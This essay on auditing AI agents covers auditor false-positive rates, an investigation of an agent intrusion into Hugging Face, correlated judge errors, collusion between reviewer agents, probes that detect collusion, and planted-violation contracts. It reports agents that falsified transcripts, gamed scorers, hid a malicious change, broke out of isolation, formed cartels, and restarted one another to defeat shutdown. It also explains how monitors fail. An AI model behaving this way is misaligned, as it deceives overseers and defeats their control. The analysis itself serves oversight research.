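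| Transcripts with misconduct | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,500 | 4,500 | 68% |
| 1% | 950 | 4,950 | 16% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 4,995 | 2% |

The share of an auditor's flags that are correct depends on how common misconduct is, which statisticians call the base-rate problem. It is easy to overlook in a test like MALT, where misconduct is far more common than the owner of an AI system would hope. On METR's 103 natural cases of reward hacking and 1,014 confirmed benign transcripts, an auditor that catches 87% of the cases at a 5% false positive rate would produce about 90 correct flags and 51 false ones, so 64% of its flags would be correct. If misconduct occurred in 1% of transcripts, only 15% of its flags would be correct.

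Somebody would have to read the 5,900 flagged transcripts, and the auditor would still have missed 50 cases. At ten minutes per transcript, the reading would take one person about 980 hours, or nearly half a year of full-time work. At thirty transcripts a week, it would take almost four years.

The owner could demand a lower false positive rate. At 0.5%, the auditor would raise only 495 false flags, and if it still caught 95% of the misconduct, 66% of its flags would be right. But a stricter threshold would probably make it miss more misconduct, and METR reports that its own auditors need significant improvement before they suit users who can tolerate very few false alarms.

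Another option is to have a second auditor review the 5,900 flags. If it is equally accurate and makes its mistakes independently, about 903 correct flags and 248 false ones remain, so 78% of the remaining flags are correct. The two auditors together now miss about 97 cases. These figures depend heavily on the mistakes being independent, and two auditors that run on the same model may misread the same passages.

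If the owner penalised every flagged agent without reading the transcripts, the policy would deter misconduct effectively, because misconduct would raise an agent's chance of a penalty from 5% to 95%. But when 1% of transcripts contain misconduct, 84% of the penalties would fall on agents that had done nothing wrong.

### Counting misconduct without catching all of it

Hall and Thompson found that the harder they tried to catch every real problem, the more false alarms they had to sort through. They conclude that the auditors they tested are not a feasible way to catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misconduct is. The estimate can be good even when most individual flags are wrong, because the owner can correct for the false ones:

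share with misconduct = (share flagged − false positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false positive rate)

In the example, the auditor flags 5.9% of transcripts. Subtracting 5% leaves 0.9%, and dividing by 90% gives the true figure of 1%.

The correction is accurate only if the error rates used in it are accurate. If the false positive rate is 6% but the owner assumes it is 5%, the auditor will flag 6.89% of transcripts and she will calculate that 2.1% contain misconduct, about twice the true figure. She can guard against this by having people read a random sample of the flagged transcripts. If they read 300 of the original 5,900, they would find that about 48 were correctly flagged, which implies about 940 correct flags in total, give or take 250.

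Sampling is much less useful for finding what the auditor missed. The 50 missed cases are scattered among 94,100 unflagged transcripts, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain half a case on average. Reviewers would probably find none, and that result would still be compatible with more than 250 missed cases.

A change in the rate of misconduct is easier to measure than the rate itself, provided the auditor's error rates stay the same. For example, an auditor that catches 95% of misconduct and wrongly flags 5% of honest transcripts will flag 5.9% of all transcripts when the misconduct rate is 1%, and 6.8% when it is 2%. An error in the assumed false positive rate has little effect on the estimated rise. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* applies AI judges to 8,600 transcripts of real coding work, partly to learn whether misbehaviour is becoming more or less common. The judges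 look for agents that oversell their success or weaken monitoring or review. Using real work avoids relying on tests, where a model may behave differently if it suspects it is being tested.

The error rates may change just when the owner most needs the comparison. Help Net Security notes that a new model behaves differently as soon as it goes into use, while the monitor keeps applying rules based on the old model's behaviour until someone updates them. If agents learn to hide their misconduct, the monitor detects less of it, and the drop in flags looks the same as better behaviour.

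### The audit after the Hugging Face incident

The intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, grew out of a test of hacking skill. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents through the test and intended to keep them isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and more than half of these joined the intrusion. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), many of the agents had tasks that could not be completed as instructed, and they were looking for ways to fool the automated scorer and hoped to find clues at Hugging Face.

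The investigation was a large audit of AI agents by other AI agents. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other. GPT-5.6 Sol agents, which often managed layers of sub-agents, did most of the analysis. This used roughly $400,000 of model time, or about $300 per transcript, which OpenAI provided free.

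The analysis included twelve sweeps through the full set of transcripts, each for a different behaviour, such as deceiving humans or deleting messages. The model listed relevant passages and rated their importance from 1 to 5, and further agents studied the highest-rated passages and wrote well over a thousand pages of reports. The three investigators did not have time to read even this reduced material in full, and left much of the analysis from several sweeps unread.

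Wijk and colleagues warn that their analysis agents were often unreliable. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the investigators took some time to notice. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project under a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent that wrote up the episode did not make the deception clear. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to look again, it replied that the first one may have overstated the problem, since the other agents on the message board had approved the change. Help Net Security describes a similar weakness in human reviewers, who tend to accept an agent's stated intention when they read its explanation along with its code.

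The investigators also could not rule out that the analysis agents had deliberately misled them. They noticed no lies but were not confident that they would have detected one. Separately, the analysis agents may have been biased towards their own model family, since they ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5% of the agents in the incident.

Some of the evidence was also false. The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts to see how they had solved their tasks, so they worked on ways to falsify the transcripts. At least 96 transcripts record actions that differ from what the agent did, although all those the investigators found were small, obvious trials. An early sweep for deception missed all of this falsification. A later sweep designed to find it identified the 96 cases but missed others, including some by the agent that founded the message board. AgentCity's safeguard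 against altered logs would not have prevented this, because the entries were false when they were first written.

Estimates of how common a behaviour was depended heavily on how it was defined. A sweep that used a narrow definition of interest in tampering with transcripts found it in at least 20% of the agents. Earlier estimates, which used looser criteria and included some other ways of tampering with the scorer, were around 50%.

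One of the most useful checks in the investigation tested whether transcripts were missing. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators drew 100 messages at random from the message board and tried to trace each one to its author. Of the 15 that concerned the attack, they could trace only three to an agent in their set. OpenAI ran a larger version of the test and concluded that the set held roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then provided about 1,200 transcripts, some of which overlapped with the first set, and 93 of a new sample of 100 messages could be traced to the exact action that wrote them. Scoring the first 285 transcripts, however accurately, could not have revealed that most of the evidence was missing.

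Wijk and colleagues believe that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the analysis agents' errors. They also believe it would have been completely infeasible for people to do a similar investigation in the time available without AI.

### Checking the files as well as the transcript

An auditor relies less on an agent's own account if it also examines the files the agent leaves behind. In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) built an inspection agent that does this for agents attempting machine-learning research. The inspector, which runs on GPT-5, compares the scoring program with the original to detect changes, looks for evidence that the experiments ran, and traces each reported result to the file it came from. It returns a verdict of "pass", "suspicious" or "needs review". An inspection costs about 59 cents and takes seven minutes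 on average.

The inspector found agents that had copied results from other runs, combined figures from incompatible experiments or invented results. Of its 46 verdicts, 15 were "pass", 15 "suspicious" and 16 "needs review". Garikaparthi and colleagues reviewed the verdicts by hand and found cheating in every case marked "suspicious".

The sample is small, though. Six of the 46 verdicts appear to come from test cases that the researchers built to tune the inspector's instructions, and four of those six were "suspicious". The other eleven "suspicious" verdicts, on real runs, were all correct, which is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 24%.

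The study uses "false negative" in two senses. The text reports that the inspector had a high "false negative rate", by which it means that the inspector marked benign runs for review. That is a mild kind of false alarm. The caption to the results table uses the term in its normal sense, for misconduct that an auditor fails to flag, and says that some cheating may have gone unflagged. The study gives no figure for how much, so the inspector's detection rate is unknown. If people had to read every run that did not pass, they would read 31 of the 46, or about 67,000 of 100,000 transcripts at the same rate.

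## Can agents check each other if they share a model or have reasons to collude?

A second auditor is useful only to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the first. The same is true of the reviewer, the auditor and the appeals panel in the maintenance service, which can fail the owner together in two ways. In a correlated failure, several agents make the same mistake for a shared reason, such as a common underlying model, and nobody notices the fault. In collusion, an agent notices the fault but lets it through because it benefits or is helping another agent.

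In both cases, the owner sees a bad change that every check approved, but the remedies differ. If none of the reviewers can see the fault, rewarding them for finding it won't help, and she needs a different kind of reviewer. If they have found the fault and are colluding to hide it, she has to make silence less rewarding or stop them from reaching a deal.

### Three reviewers with one blind spot

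Suppose three reviewers each miss 10% of faults. If their misses are independent, all three miss the same fault 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of the time, so 10 faults in 10,000 get through. But suppose half of each reviewer's misses come from a flaw they all share. Perhaps none of them understands how one country rounds its sales tax. All three miss those faults, which make up 5% of the total, and their other misses rarely coincide, so about 500 faults in 10,000 get through.

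If the owner tested the reviewers one at a time, she would measure a 10% miss rate in both cases. Adding more reviewers with the same flaw wouldn't help, since all ten of them would still miss 5% of faults. To detect the problem, she has to give all the reviewers the same faults and count how often they miss the same ones.

### How often do models make the same mistakes?

Most measurements of shared error come from models used as judges, for example to decide which of two answers is better. Researchers report the correlation between the judges' errors, which is 0 if the judges err independently and 1 if they always err on the same items. In the example with the common flaw, the correlation between any two reviewers is about 0.47.

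The best current models' errors are even more correlated, according to Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. They tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, on 400 pairs of answers. Each model picked the better answer 91–93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Across a larger group of leading models, the errors of judges from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among three Google models.

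A standard formula converts the correlation into an equivalent number of independent judges:

effective number = judges ÷ (1 + (judges − 1) × average correlation)

Three judges with a correlation of 0.56 are equivalent to 3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4, independent judges. Hossain and colleagues also built ten judges by giving each of five smaller models two styles of prompt. These had a correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges.

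A more independent panel is not always more accurate. When Hossain and colleagues added five of the smaller judges to six leading ones, the effective number of independent judges rose from 1.9 to 3.8. But a majority vote of this mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, while GPT, Claude and Grok alone reached 93.3%. The smaller judges made different mistakes from the leading ones, but also many more. On a second set of questions, about safety, the leading models were much less accurate and the mixed panel did best.

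Nobody has established why the leading models share so many errors. The correlation hardly changed when Hossain and colleagues adjusted for how hard each question was for the smaller judges. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and another kind of judge, called a decision model, with the language models repeating nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. Shared training could explain this, but so could conventions missing from the instructions, or disagreement among the human raters who supplied the reference answers.

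*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), an earlier study, found similar results with older models. Nine judges from seven model families were asked whether one sentence followed from another. The panel was equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. It was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member and about 94% for a simulated panel with the same individual error rates but independent errors. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When they all gave the same answer, they were wrong about one time in eleven. Some of these errors are debatable, because the "right" answer was whatever most of 100 people chose, and Kohli deliberately included items on which people disagreed.

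### Is a different model a better reviewer?

A reviewer has to find faults as well as judge prepared answers, so experiments on finding faults are more relevant to the owner. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and writing produced by Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by fresh copies of Claude together found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%.

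The mixed pair did not find significantly more errors than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the evidence for mixing models is weaker than it looks. GPT-5.4 may simply have been a better reviewer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model from another company, was no better than Claude at reviewing Claude's work. Song also discarded one set of Claude reviews because he could not confirm that the records were unedited, and he describes the remaining Claude records as unverified.

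In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each write programs for 116 tasks and then review their own or the other's drafts. The table gives the share of final programs that passed hidden tests.

| Writer | No review | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

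When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's drafts, it fixed three programs and broke thirteen. When Claude reviewed its own drafts, it fixed three and broke three. Claude, the stronger programmer, was the better reviewer of both models' drafts. GPT-5.5 still improved its own drafts considerably, even though it had the same blind spots as reviewer and author. The reviewers rewrote the programs and could not run them, so the damage may not extend to a reviewer that only approves or rejects programs, though such a reviewer could still reject a working one.

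For the owner, a different model is therefore worth trying, but it does not guarantee a better check. Running the program is a more dependably independent check because the result doesn't depend on any model's reading of the code, although a model may still have chosen the tests.

### Do models favour their own work?

A reviewer that shares the worker's model may be lenient simply because it favours the worker's writing style. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) measured this with medical answers by comparing a model's ranking of its own answer with outside judges' rankings of the same answer. In one set of tests, every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than the outsiders did. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias, so the owner can't solve the problem by removing the worker's name from its changes.

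Findings differ on how specific the preference is. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) re-examined data on "AI-AI bias", the tendency of language models to prefer text written by language models. It found that the models shared this preference, with no detectable extra preference for their own text. If that is right, changing the reviewer's model will do little to reduce the bias, and a human programmer's changes may get a harsher review than the worker agent's.

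Models may also favour other models from their own family. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) distinguishes a model's preference for its own output from its preference for its family's, and notes that either can be mistaken for a real difference in quality. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested models that handle images as well as text. Every judge showed some self-preference, and nine of twelve pairings between different Qwen models showed a preference within the family. However, *CAREBench* (2026) found no strong pattern of this kind when models graded one another's responses for risks to children. A detailed grading standard may have helped, but *The Judge Is Not Impartial* cites earlier work in which self-preference persisted even under fully objective standards.

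### Is a shared model like a political party?

Madison expected each branch of government to defend its own powers. In *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (2006), the legal scholars Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argued that competition between political parties soon replaced competition between branches. A member of Congress from the president's party shares the president's electoral fortunes and so has little reason to investigate him. The checks between the two branches therefore weaken when one party holds both and recover when control is divided, even though the constitutional text stays the same. One remedy they considered was to give the minority party more power over oversight.

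A shared model resembles a political party in that it connects offices that look separate on paper, as the nobility did in Montesquieu's Venice. But the two weaken checks for different reasons. Politicians who protect their own president can usually see the scandal and have a reason to ignore it, so better incentives might change their behaviour. Reviewers that share a model with the worker may miss a fault without trying to protect the worker, and incentives won't help a reviewer that can't detect the problem. An opposition party also has a reason to look for faults, because it gains from exposing them. A reviewer from another model family brings a different view at best, and the owner still has to give it a reason to look hard.

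Sharing a model also constrains agents more than belonging to a party constrains politicians, who sometimes rebel. A company that updates a model can change the behaviour of every copy on the same day, perhaps without the owner's knowledge.

Agents with a common owner may resemble members of a political party more than agents that share a model do. If one firm supplies both the worker and the reviewer and earns money from every approved change, the two have a common interest even if they run on different models. Two copies of one model that work for competing firms may share blind spots but have opposed interests. The system's owner therefore needs to know which model each agent uses and who gains from its decisions.

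### The supervisor who can be bribed

In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986), the economist Jean Tirole gave the standard account of collusion between a supervisor and a worker. In his model, a principal hires a supervisor because the worker knows something the principal doesn't. The supervisor sometimes finds evidence of what the worker knows, and can hide that evidence but not forge it.

Suppose the worker agent charges for a difficult repair when the repair was easy, and will lose 100 if the owner finds out. It will pay a supervisor up to 100 to keep quiet, so the owner must offer the supervisor at least 100 for reporting. If bribes are hard to pass on, and one that costs the worker 100 is worth only 60 to the supervisor, a reward of 60 is enough. The owner can also reduce the amount at stake, for example by paying less extra for difficult repairs, but the worker then has less reason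 to take them on. The threat of collusion therefore leaves the owner worse off even if she prevents every bribe.

Agents can bribe each other with things other than money. In Cahyono's code-checking experiment, each agent could accept its partner's work and have its own accepted in return. A reviewer whose training rewards finishing quickly might accept an easy-to-read change without further questions.

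Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort extended this kind of analysis in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (1999). They showed that splitting a regulator in two can make capture cheaper to prevent, because each half has less information and so less discretion to abuse.

Suppose an inspector checks the overcharged repair twice, and each check has a 50% chance of producing evidence. The inspector finds something 75% of the time, and the owner pays the reward of 100 each time, so she pays 75 on average. Now suppose she has two inspectors check once each, and neither they nor the worker know what the other inspector found. Silencing one inspector is worth only 50 to the worker, because the other will still report the overcharge half the time. The owner can therefore offer 50 per report. The two inspectors make one report between them on average, so she pays 50 instead of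 75.

The saving disappears if the worker can make a single deal with both inspectors. Such a deal would protect the worker whenever either inspector had evidence, so it would be worth 75 on average, and the owner would have to raise the rewards until they cost her 75 again. If the inspectors are copies of one model, a single deal is easier to make, because an offer or argument that works on one will probably work on the other. The copies may also find the same evidence, in which case the second inspector adds little.

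### Anti-collusion tools for agents

Governments have used many other tools against cartels, which are groups of firms that agree not to compete. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) sorts these tools into five types and proposes a version of each for AI agents.

| Tool | Version for agents | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Lower rewards, fewer tools, exclusion from the market | Nobody may be able to tell which agent or training run caused the collusion |
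| Leniency and whistleblowing | Immunity for the first agent to report; bounties; dedicated whistleblower agents | False reports, and agents that collude in order to report |
| Monitoring and auditing | Complete logs, overseer agents, random audits | Similar agents may act alike without coordinating |
| Market design | Sealed bids, delayed information, changing partners, mixed models | The same limits hinder honest cooperation |
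| Governance | Independent oversight, rotation, gradual deployment, human shutdown | Too many interactions for people to supervise |

Leniency is the most promising of these against agents that hide their agreement well, because the evidence comes from the colluders themselves. In the European truck cartel, the manufacturer MAN revealed the arrangement and avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion. The other members paid €2.93 billion in total.

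#### Why an agent might report its partner

Suppose two agents each gain 20 by colluding if neither reports. If one reports, it gives up its 20 and pays nothing, while the other loses its 20 and pays a fine of 100. An agent that expects its partner to report with probability q, and that could report first itself, will gain from staying silent only if

20 × (1 − q) − 100 × q > 0

This is true only when q is below one in six. Each agent may therefore report because it fears the other will, even though both would do better if both kept quiet.

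Leniency thus relies on agents distrusting each other, and copies of one model may not distrust each other much. If each copy expects the other to make the same choice, and both prefer silence, neither has much reason to fear being reported. The owner could add a bounty of 30 for reporting. Reporting would then be more profitable than silence even if the partner were certain to stay silent, but the bounty would create other problems.

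Idowu and colleagues warn that agents might take turns colluding and reporting each other. In the example, the pair loses money if the reported agent pays its fine, because the bounty is 30 and the fine is 100. But if an operator replaces the reported agent with one under another name, the fine goes unpaid and the pair gains 30 each time. Changing identities also makes immunity less valuable, because an agent that can escape punishment doesn't need it. Requiring a deposit from the agent's owner, as AgentCity does, makes this scheme harder if the deposit is larger than the bounty.

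An agent might also report an innocent competitor. Investigators can check a company's emails, but an agent may offer only its own summary or a probability of collusion as evidence. Checking each claim could cost more than the collusion. The owner could fine agents for false reports, but honest agents with incomplete evidence might then not report collusion.

Leniency is also weaker when the owner can't work out which agents colluded, because immunity only matters to an agent that could otherwise be punished. Idowu and colleagues raise this attribution problem mainly for sanctions and audits. Some agents may have no agreement to report. In the Cournot experiment, firms divided a market without exchanging messages, and an agent may collude without anything in its workings that amounts to knowing that it does.

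Colluders can also retaliate against an agent that reports them. Idowu and colleagues describe Banerjee's rule for dealing with this in pricing. The first seller to cut its price gets a guaranteed income if the others try to punish it by cutting theirs. In theory, every seller then hurries to cut first, competition returns at once, and nobody has to pay the guarantee. The rule works only where the authorities can recognise both the first cut and the punishment, which is easier with prices than with code reviews.

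### Looking for collusion inside the models

Agents may collude through messages that look innocent, so some researchers examine the models' internal activity instead. They can use a probe, a simple classifier that estimates whether the numbers a model computes while producing text resemble those of a colluding agent. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) introduces NARCBench, a set of tests for such methods.

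In its main test, four agents discuss a decision and vote. In half the runs, two of them have a private channel for planning and secret instructions to push for a worse option. Rose and colleagues trained a probe on these discussions and combined its scores for the four agents in different ways. One method uses only the highest score, and another measures how far the two highest scores are from the other two. They then applied the methods, without retraining, to other tasks, including sabotaged code reviews and a blackjack game in which one player counts cards and signals to a partner through ordinary table talk.

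Rose and colleagues measure detection by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen colluding run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In the blackjack game, the best method for each of four models scored between 0.99 and 1.00. Reading the conversation worked much worse. According to Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?*, Claude Sonnet 5 marked every run as collusion when the researchers told it to look for suspicious behaviour.

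The probes were much weaker on the other tasks. At a false positive rate of 1%, the best method caught only 38% of collusion. If 1% of groups colluded, about 28% of that method's flags would be correct. The best method also varied between models and tasks, so an owner could not know beforehand which to use.

The colluders in NARCBench were following instructions. Rose and colleagues also tried the probes on agents that had not been told to collude but accepted each other's work without enough information to check it. The five methods scored between 0.49 and 0.73, and three of them were no better than chance. Only 2 of the 229 collusive episodes contained any written sign of collusion, although some of the others may have reflected poor judgment rather than collusion.

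Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, found a more basic problem. Every colluder in NARCBench had instructions to collude and no honest agent did, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instructions. Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the same instructions but refused to follow them. The published method could not distinguish these agents from the colluders (AUROC 0.46). A stronger probe, trained with the refusers included, separated the two groups with a score of 1.00, but its score fell to 0.61 when the instructions were removed from the model's input.

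The timing of the test can also inflate results. A rule that looked for votes for the colluders' option scored 0.990 after the vote but detected nothing before it. Detection before the vote is more useful because the owner can still stop the decision. It is also harder for anyone reading the discussion, because in 57% of attempts no colluder had openly argued for the colluders' option by then.

Mohsin and Rahman did find some trace of the decision to collude. They gave agents identical instructions with a free choice and trained a probe on what the agents chose. It scored 0.73 with the instructions removed, though as a monitor it caught only 45% of attempts at a 1% false positive rate. Probes also scored 0.995 on agents that had acquired the goal through training and had no instructions to collude, but the probes may have detected traces of that training rather than the goal. The owner of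 the maintenance service can use a probe only if she has access to the model's internal activity, and a company that rents its reviewer from another firm usually doesn't have that access.

### Can people keep rival AIs from colluding?

Researchers have long disagreed about whether AI systems could still check one another once they became much more capable than people. Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) and *Applying Superintelligence Without Collusion* (2022) that people could use such systems to check one another. A deception succeeds only if every system involved keeps up the same story, and one honest answer can expose it. People can make such coordination harder by using many systems with different training and tasks, limiting what the systems remember, and controlling how they communicate. A system that answers a single question, without knowing who else will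 answer it, has little opportunity to negotiate with the others.

David Brin, a scientist and novelist, proposed more open competition among AI systems in his essay *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else* (2023). He wanted each system to have a distinct, lasting identity, so that people could hold it responsible and reward it for exposing the misdeeds of other systems. His model was human society, where people defend themselves against a clever lawyer by hiring another.

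Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected schemes that rely on AI systems to check each other in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022). He argued that sufficiently intelligent systems could coordinate by reasoning about each other's code, even if people had set them up as rivals, and could agree to divide their gains and act as a single agent. He argued that people couldn't join the agreement because they couldn't reliably reason about the systems' code or offer comparable assurance about their own behaviour.

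*Program Equilibrium* (Moshe Tennenholtz, 2004) shows that, in principle, players who submit programs that can read each other can cooperate safely even in a game played once. Both submit the same program, which cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and refuses otherwise. A player who changed their program would therefore lose the other's cooperation. Large language models are much harder to analyse than a few lines of code, but copies of one model at least start out identical.

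| | What the argument assumes |
|---|---|
| Drexler | People control the systems' memory, communication and variety, and at least some systems will give an honest answer |
| Brin | Systems keep lasting identities, value what people can offer or withhold, and stay close enough in power to restrain one another |
| Yudkowsky | Systems can predict one another reliably, have goals that conflict with human ones, and gain more from a deal among themselves than from helping people |

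Current evidence most undermines the assumption that separation is easy to maintain. The Hugging Face intrusion, by agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate, shows that people can believe Drexler's conditions are met when they aren't. It doesn't refute his argument, which depends on those conditions. The agents could coordinate through ordinary messages, so they didn't need the kind of reasoning that Yudkowsky described. No one has tested whether far more capable systems would reach a binding agreement, or whether they would prefer to expose one another, as Brin hopes.

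### Why safe parts need not make a safe group

A group of agents may be unsafe even if each one has passed a safety test. In August 2026 Anderson argued in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an analysis for the Cooperative AI Foundation, that many safety properties of individual agents do not carry over to a group. For example, a hacking group known as GTG-1002 divided an espionage campaign into tasks that looked harmless and gave them to separate Claude agents. Each agent could refuse an obviously harmful request, but none received one. A monitor that reads one agent's work at a time can miss the harm for the same reason.

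Corrigibility, the property of accepting correction or shutdown, can fail in a similar way. Anderson cites work by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond showing that individually corrigible agents can be collectively incorrigible. A simple example, separate from their proof, is a service with three agents that each stop when the owner tells them to, but also restart any other agent that goes silent, to keep the service running. When the owner stops the first agent, the second restarts it. When she stops the second, the third restarts it. Every agent obeys her, but the service keeps running, and testing each agent alone would not reveal the problem.

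Groups can also change how their members behave. Anderson describes an agent in the Hugging Face intrusion that cited its peers' ongoing attacks in its reasoning. Agents that found the message board were probably already looking for ways to cheat, so it is unclear how much the group influenced them. When Anderson wrote, there was no evidence that any agent had tried to report or stop the others, which is discouraging for schemes that rely on whistleblowers.

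He distinguishes two ways such behaviour can spread. Agents can pass it to one another in messages, or many agents can pick it up from something they all read, such as a shared code library. In the maintenance service, a comment in a customer's program might lead both the worker and the reviewer to treat a security check as unnecessary. Both would then fail without having agreed to, even if each had behaved well in every earlier test.

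Anderson concludes that a monitor should always run on a different model from the agents it watches, ideally one from a different family. This may protect against a message that affects only one kind of model, but the error correlations measured by Hossain and colleagues suggest that it will help less with ordinary mistakes. Limiting what the checkers read from one another may help with both problems. Törnberg points to formal models in which more communication leads a group to agree too early. A reviewer that never sees the worker's messages can't pick up a bad idea from them, but it also misses any honest explanation they contain.

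Training agents to resist one another's influence also has a drawback. According to Anderson, when Anthropic trained Claude to withstand hostile agents, it began to lie, form cartels and threaten rivals in a simulated business competition. These behaviours disappeared from a later model after Anthropic removed both that training and training specific to business. An agent that sticks to its own task is harder for a group to recruit, but may also be harder for its owner to correct.

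## Who checks the auditors?

An auditor that reads a log carefully and finds nothing submits the same report as one that never opened the log. If the owner of the maintenance service pays the same for both reports, her auditor gains nothing by looking. She could hire a second auditor to recheck the first, but if the second reports that the first did its job, she can't tell whether the second looked either, and she would have the same doubt about a third.

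Rahman (2012), in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, proposed a contract that can end this series of monitors at the first one. In his example, Ann owns a restaurant and hires Bob to compare the till with the bills every night. If she pays him a bonus for each mismatch, he will report mismatches without counting, and if she pays a bonus for a clean result, he will report that instead. If she pays him the same whatever he reports, he has no reason to lie but also no reason to count. Economists had shown that flat pay works when checking takes the monitor no effort, but it fails if checking takes any effort.

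### Planted violations

In Rahman's solution, Ann sometimes secretly takes money from the till herself. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on all other nights only if he reports none. Bob has to count the money to know which answer will earn his wage. In the general version, the principal occasionally asks a worker in secret to break the rule, and pays the monitor for a report that matches what she asked the worker to do.

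Suppose checking a task costs the maintenance service's auditor 1, and 5% of tasks contain a planted violation. An auditor that checks every task will find a violation in one of every 20 on average, so checking pays only if each find earns at least 20. An auditor that reports a violation every time collects the same rewards without the cost of checking. To remove that advantage, penalties for false reports must average at least 1 per task. Since 95% of its reports are false, the penalty for each false report must be at least 1 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.05. Rahman's contract uses the same two amounts, 20 and 1.05, but pays the 1.05 for a correct report that nothing is wrong instead of deducting it for a false alarm.

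At exactly these amounts, the auditor is indifferent. With a reward of 30 and a penalty of 2, looking is clearly the best choice:

| What the auditor does | Rewards per task | Penalties per task | Cost of looking | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks and reports truthfully | 1.50 | 0 | 1.00 | +0.50 |
| Reports nothing, without looking | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reports a violation every time | 1.50 | 1.90 | 0 | −0.40 |

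The owner wants to plant few violations, because each one wastes some work. But if she plants them in only 1% of tasks, the reward for a find must rise to 100. Rahman shows that an owner can make planting as rare as she likes only if there is no upper limit on the rewards she can offer. An owner who can't pay more than 50 per find has to plant violations in at least 2% of tasks.

An auditor that makes mistakes needs stronger incentives, because checking the work improves its answers less than it would for an auditor that makes no mistakes. If it catches 80% of planted violations and wrongly flags 5% of proper tasks, both amounts must be a third larger, about 26.7 and 1.40.

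The owner can grade an auditor on planted cases without a second auditor, because she already knows the answers. She can also tolerate some of the auditor's shortcuts. Rahman points out that a shortcut still catches the worker's violations if it leads to the same reports as real monitoring, whatever the worker does.

Organisations were using such contracts long before Rahman analysed them. He mentions that American airport security superimposes images of bombs on baggage inspectors' screens, and that Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small tasks, mixes in images whose quality is already known. Police departments have dropped wallets of marked money near officers to see whether the officers would hand the money in.

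### What the scheme takes for granted

The contract works only if the auditor can't tell planted cases from real ones. If every planted fault has the same odd variable name, the auditor can search for that name and skip the rest of the log.

Rahman's contracts also depend on the worker not tipping off the auditor, which he calls a notable weakness. If the worker announces which violations it committed on request, both agents can stop making an effort. He replies that the worker could make such claims whether or not they were true, so the auditor may reasonably ignore them. He also gives a version of the payments under which the worker has no reason to share the secret for free, but concedes that with one worker he can't stop the auditor from buying it.

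Rahman's model also assumes that the worker follows its instructions on ordinary tasks once the incentives are right, so a report of a violation that nobody planted must be false. Real worker agents sometimes break rules without being asked, and an auditor that reported this would lose money for telling the truth. The owner therefore has to investigate such a report before penalising the auditor. *EAIR* (2026) describes a test of AI auditors that included a group of cases without planted faults. Every auditor that followed the full audit procedure still reported problems in those cases, because the workflow itself lost track of where its information came from.

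Finally, the owner can withhold the reward by denying that she planted anything. Rahman assumes that the secret instructions can be verified later. To make that possible, the owner could compute a code from her list of planted tasks and publish it before the audit starts, much as AgentCity's agents commit to their logs.

### A longer chain of auditors

If the owner has no planted cases, she might still hope that enough layers of auditors would keep one another honest. Strulovici (2021) models such layers in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*. The first monitor can investigate a suspect and accuse him, the second can investigate whether the first had any evidence, and so on. Investigating takes effort and doesn't always succeed. A monitor who discovers a false accusation can report it for a reward or hide it for a bribe.

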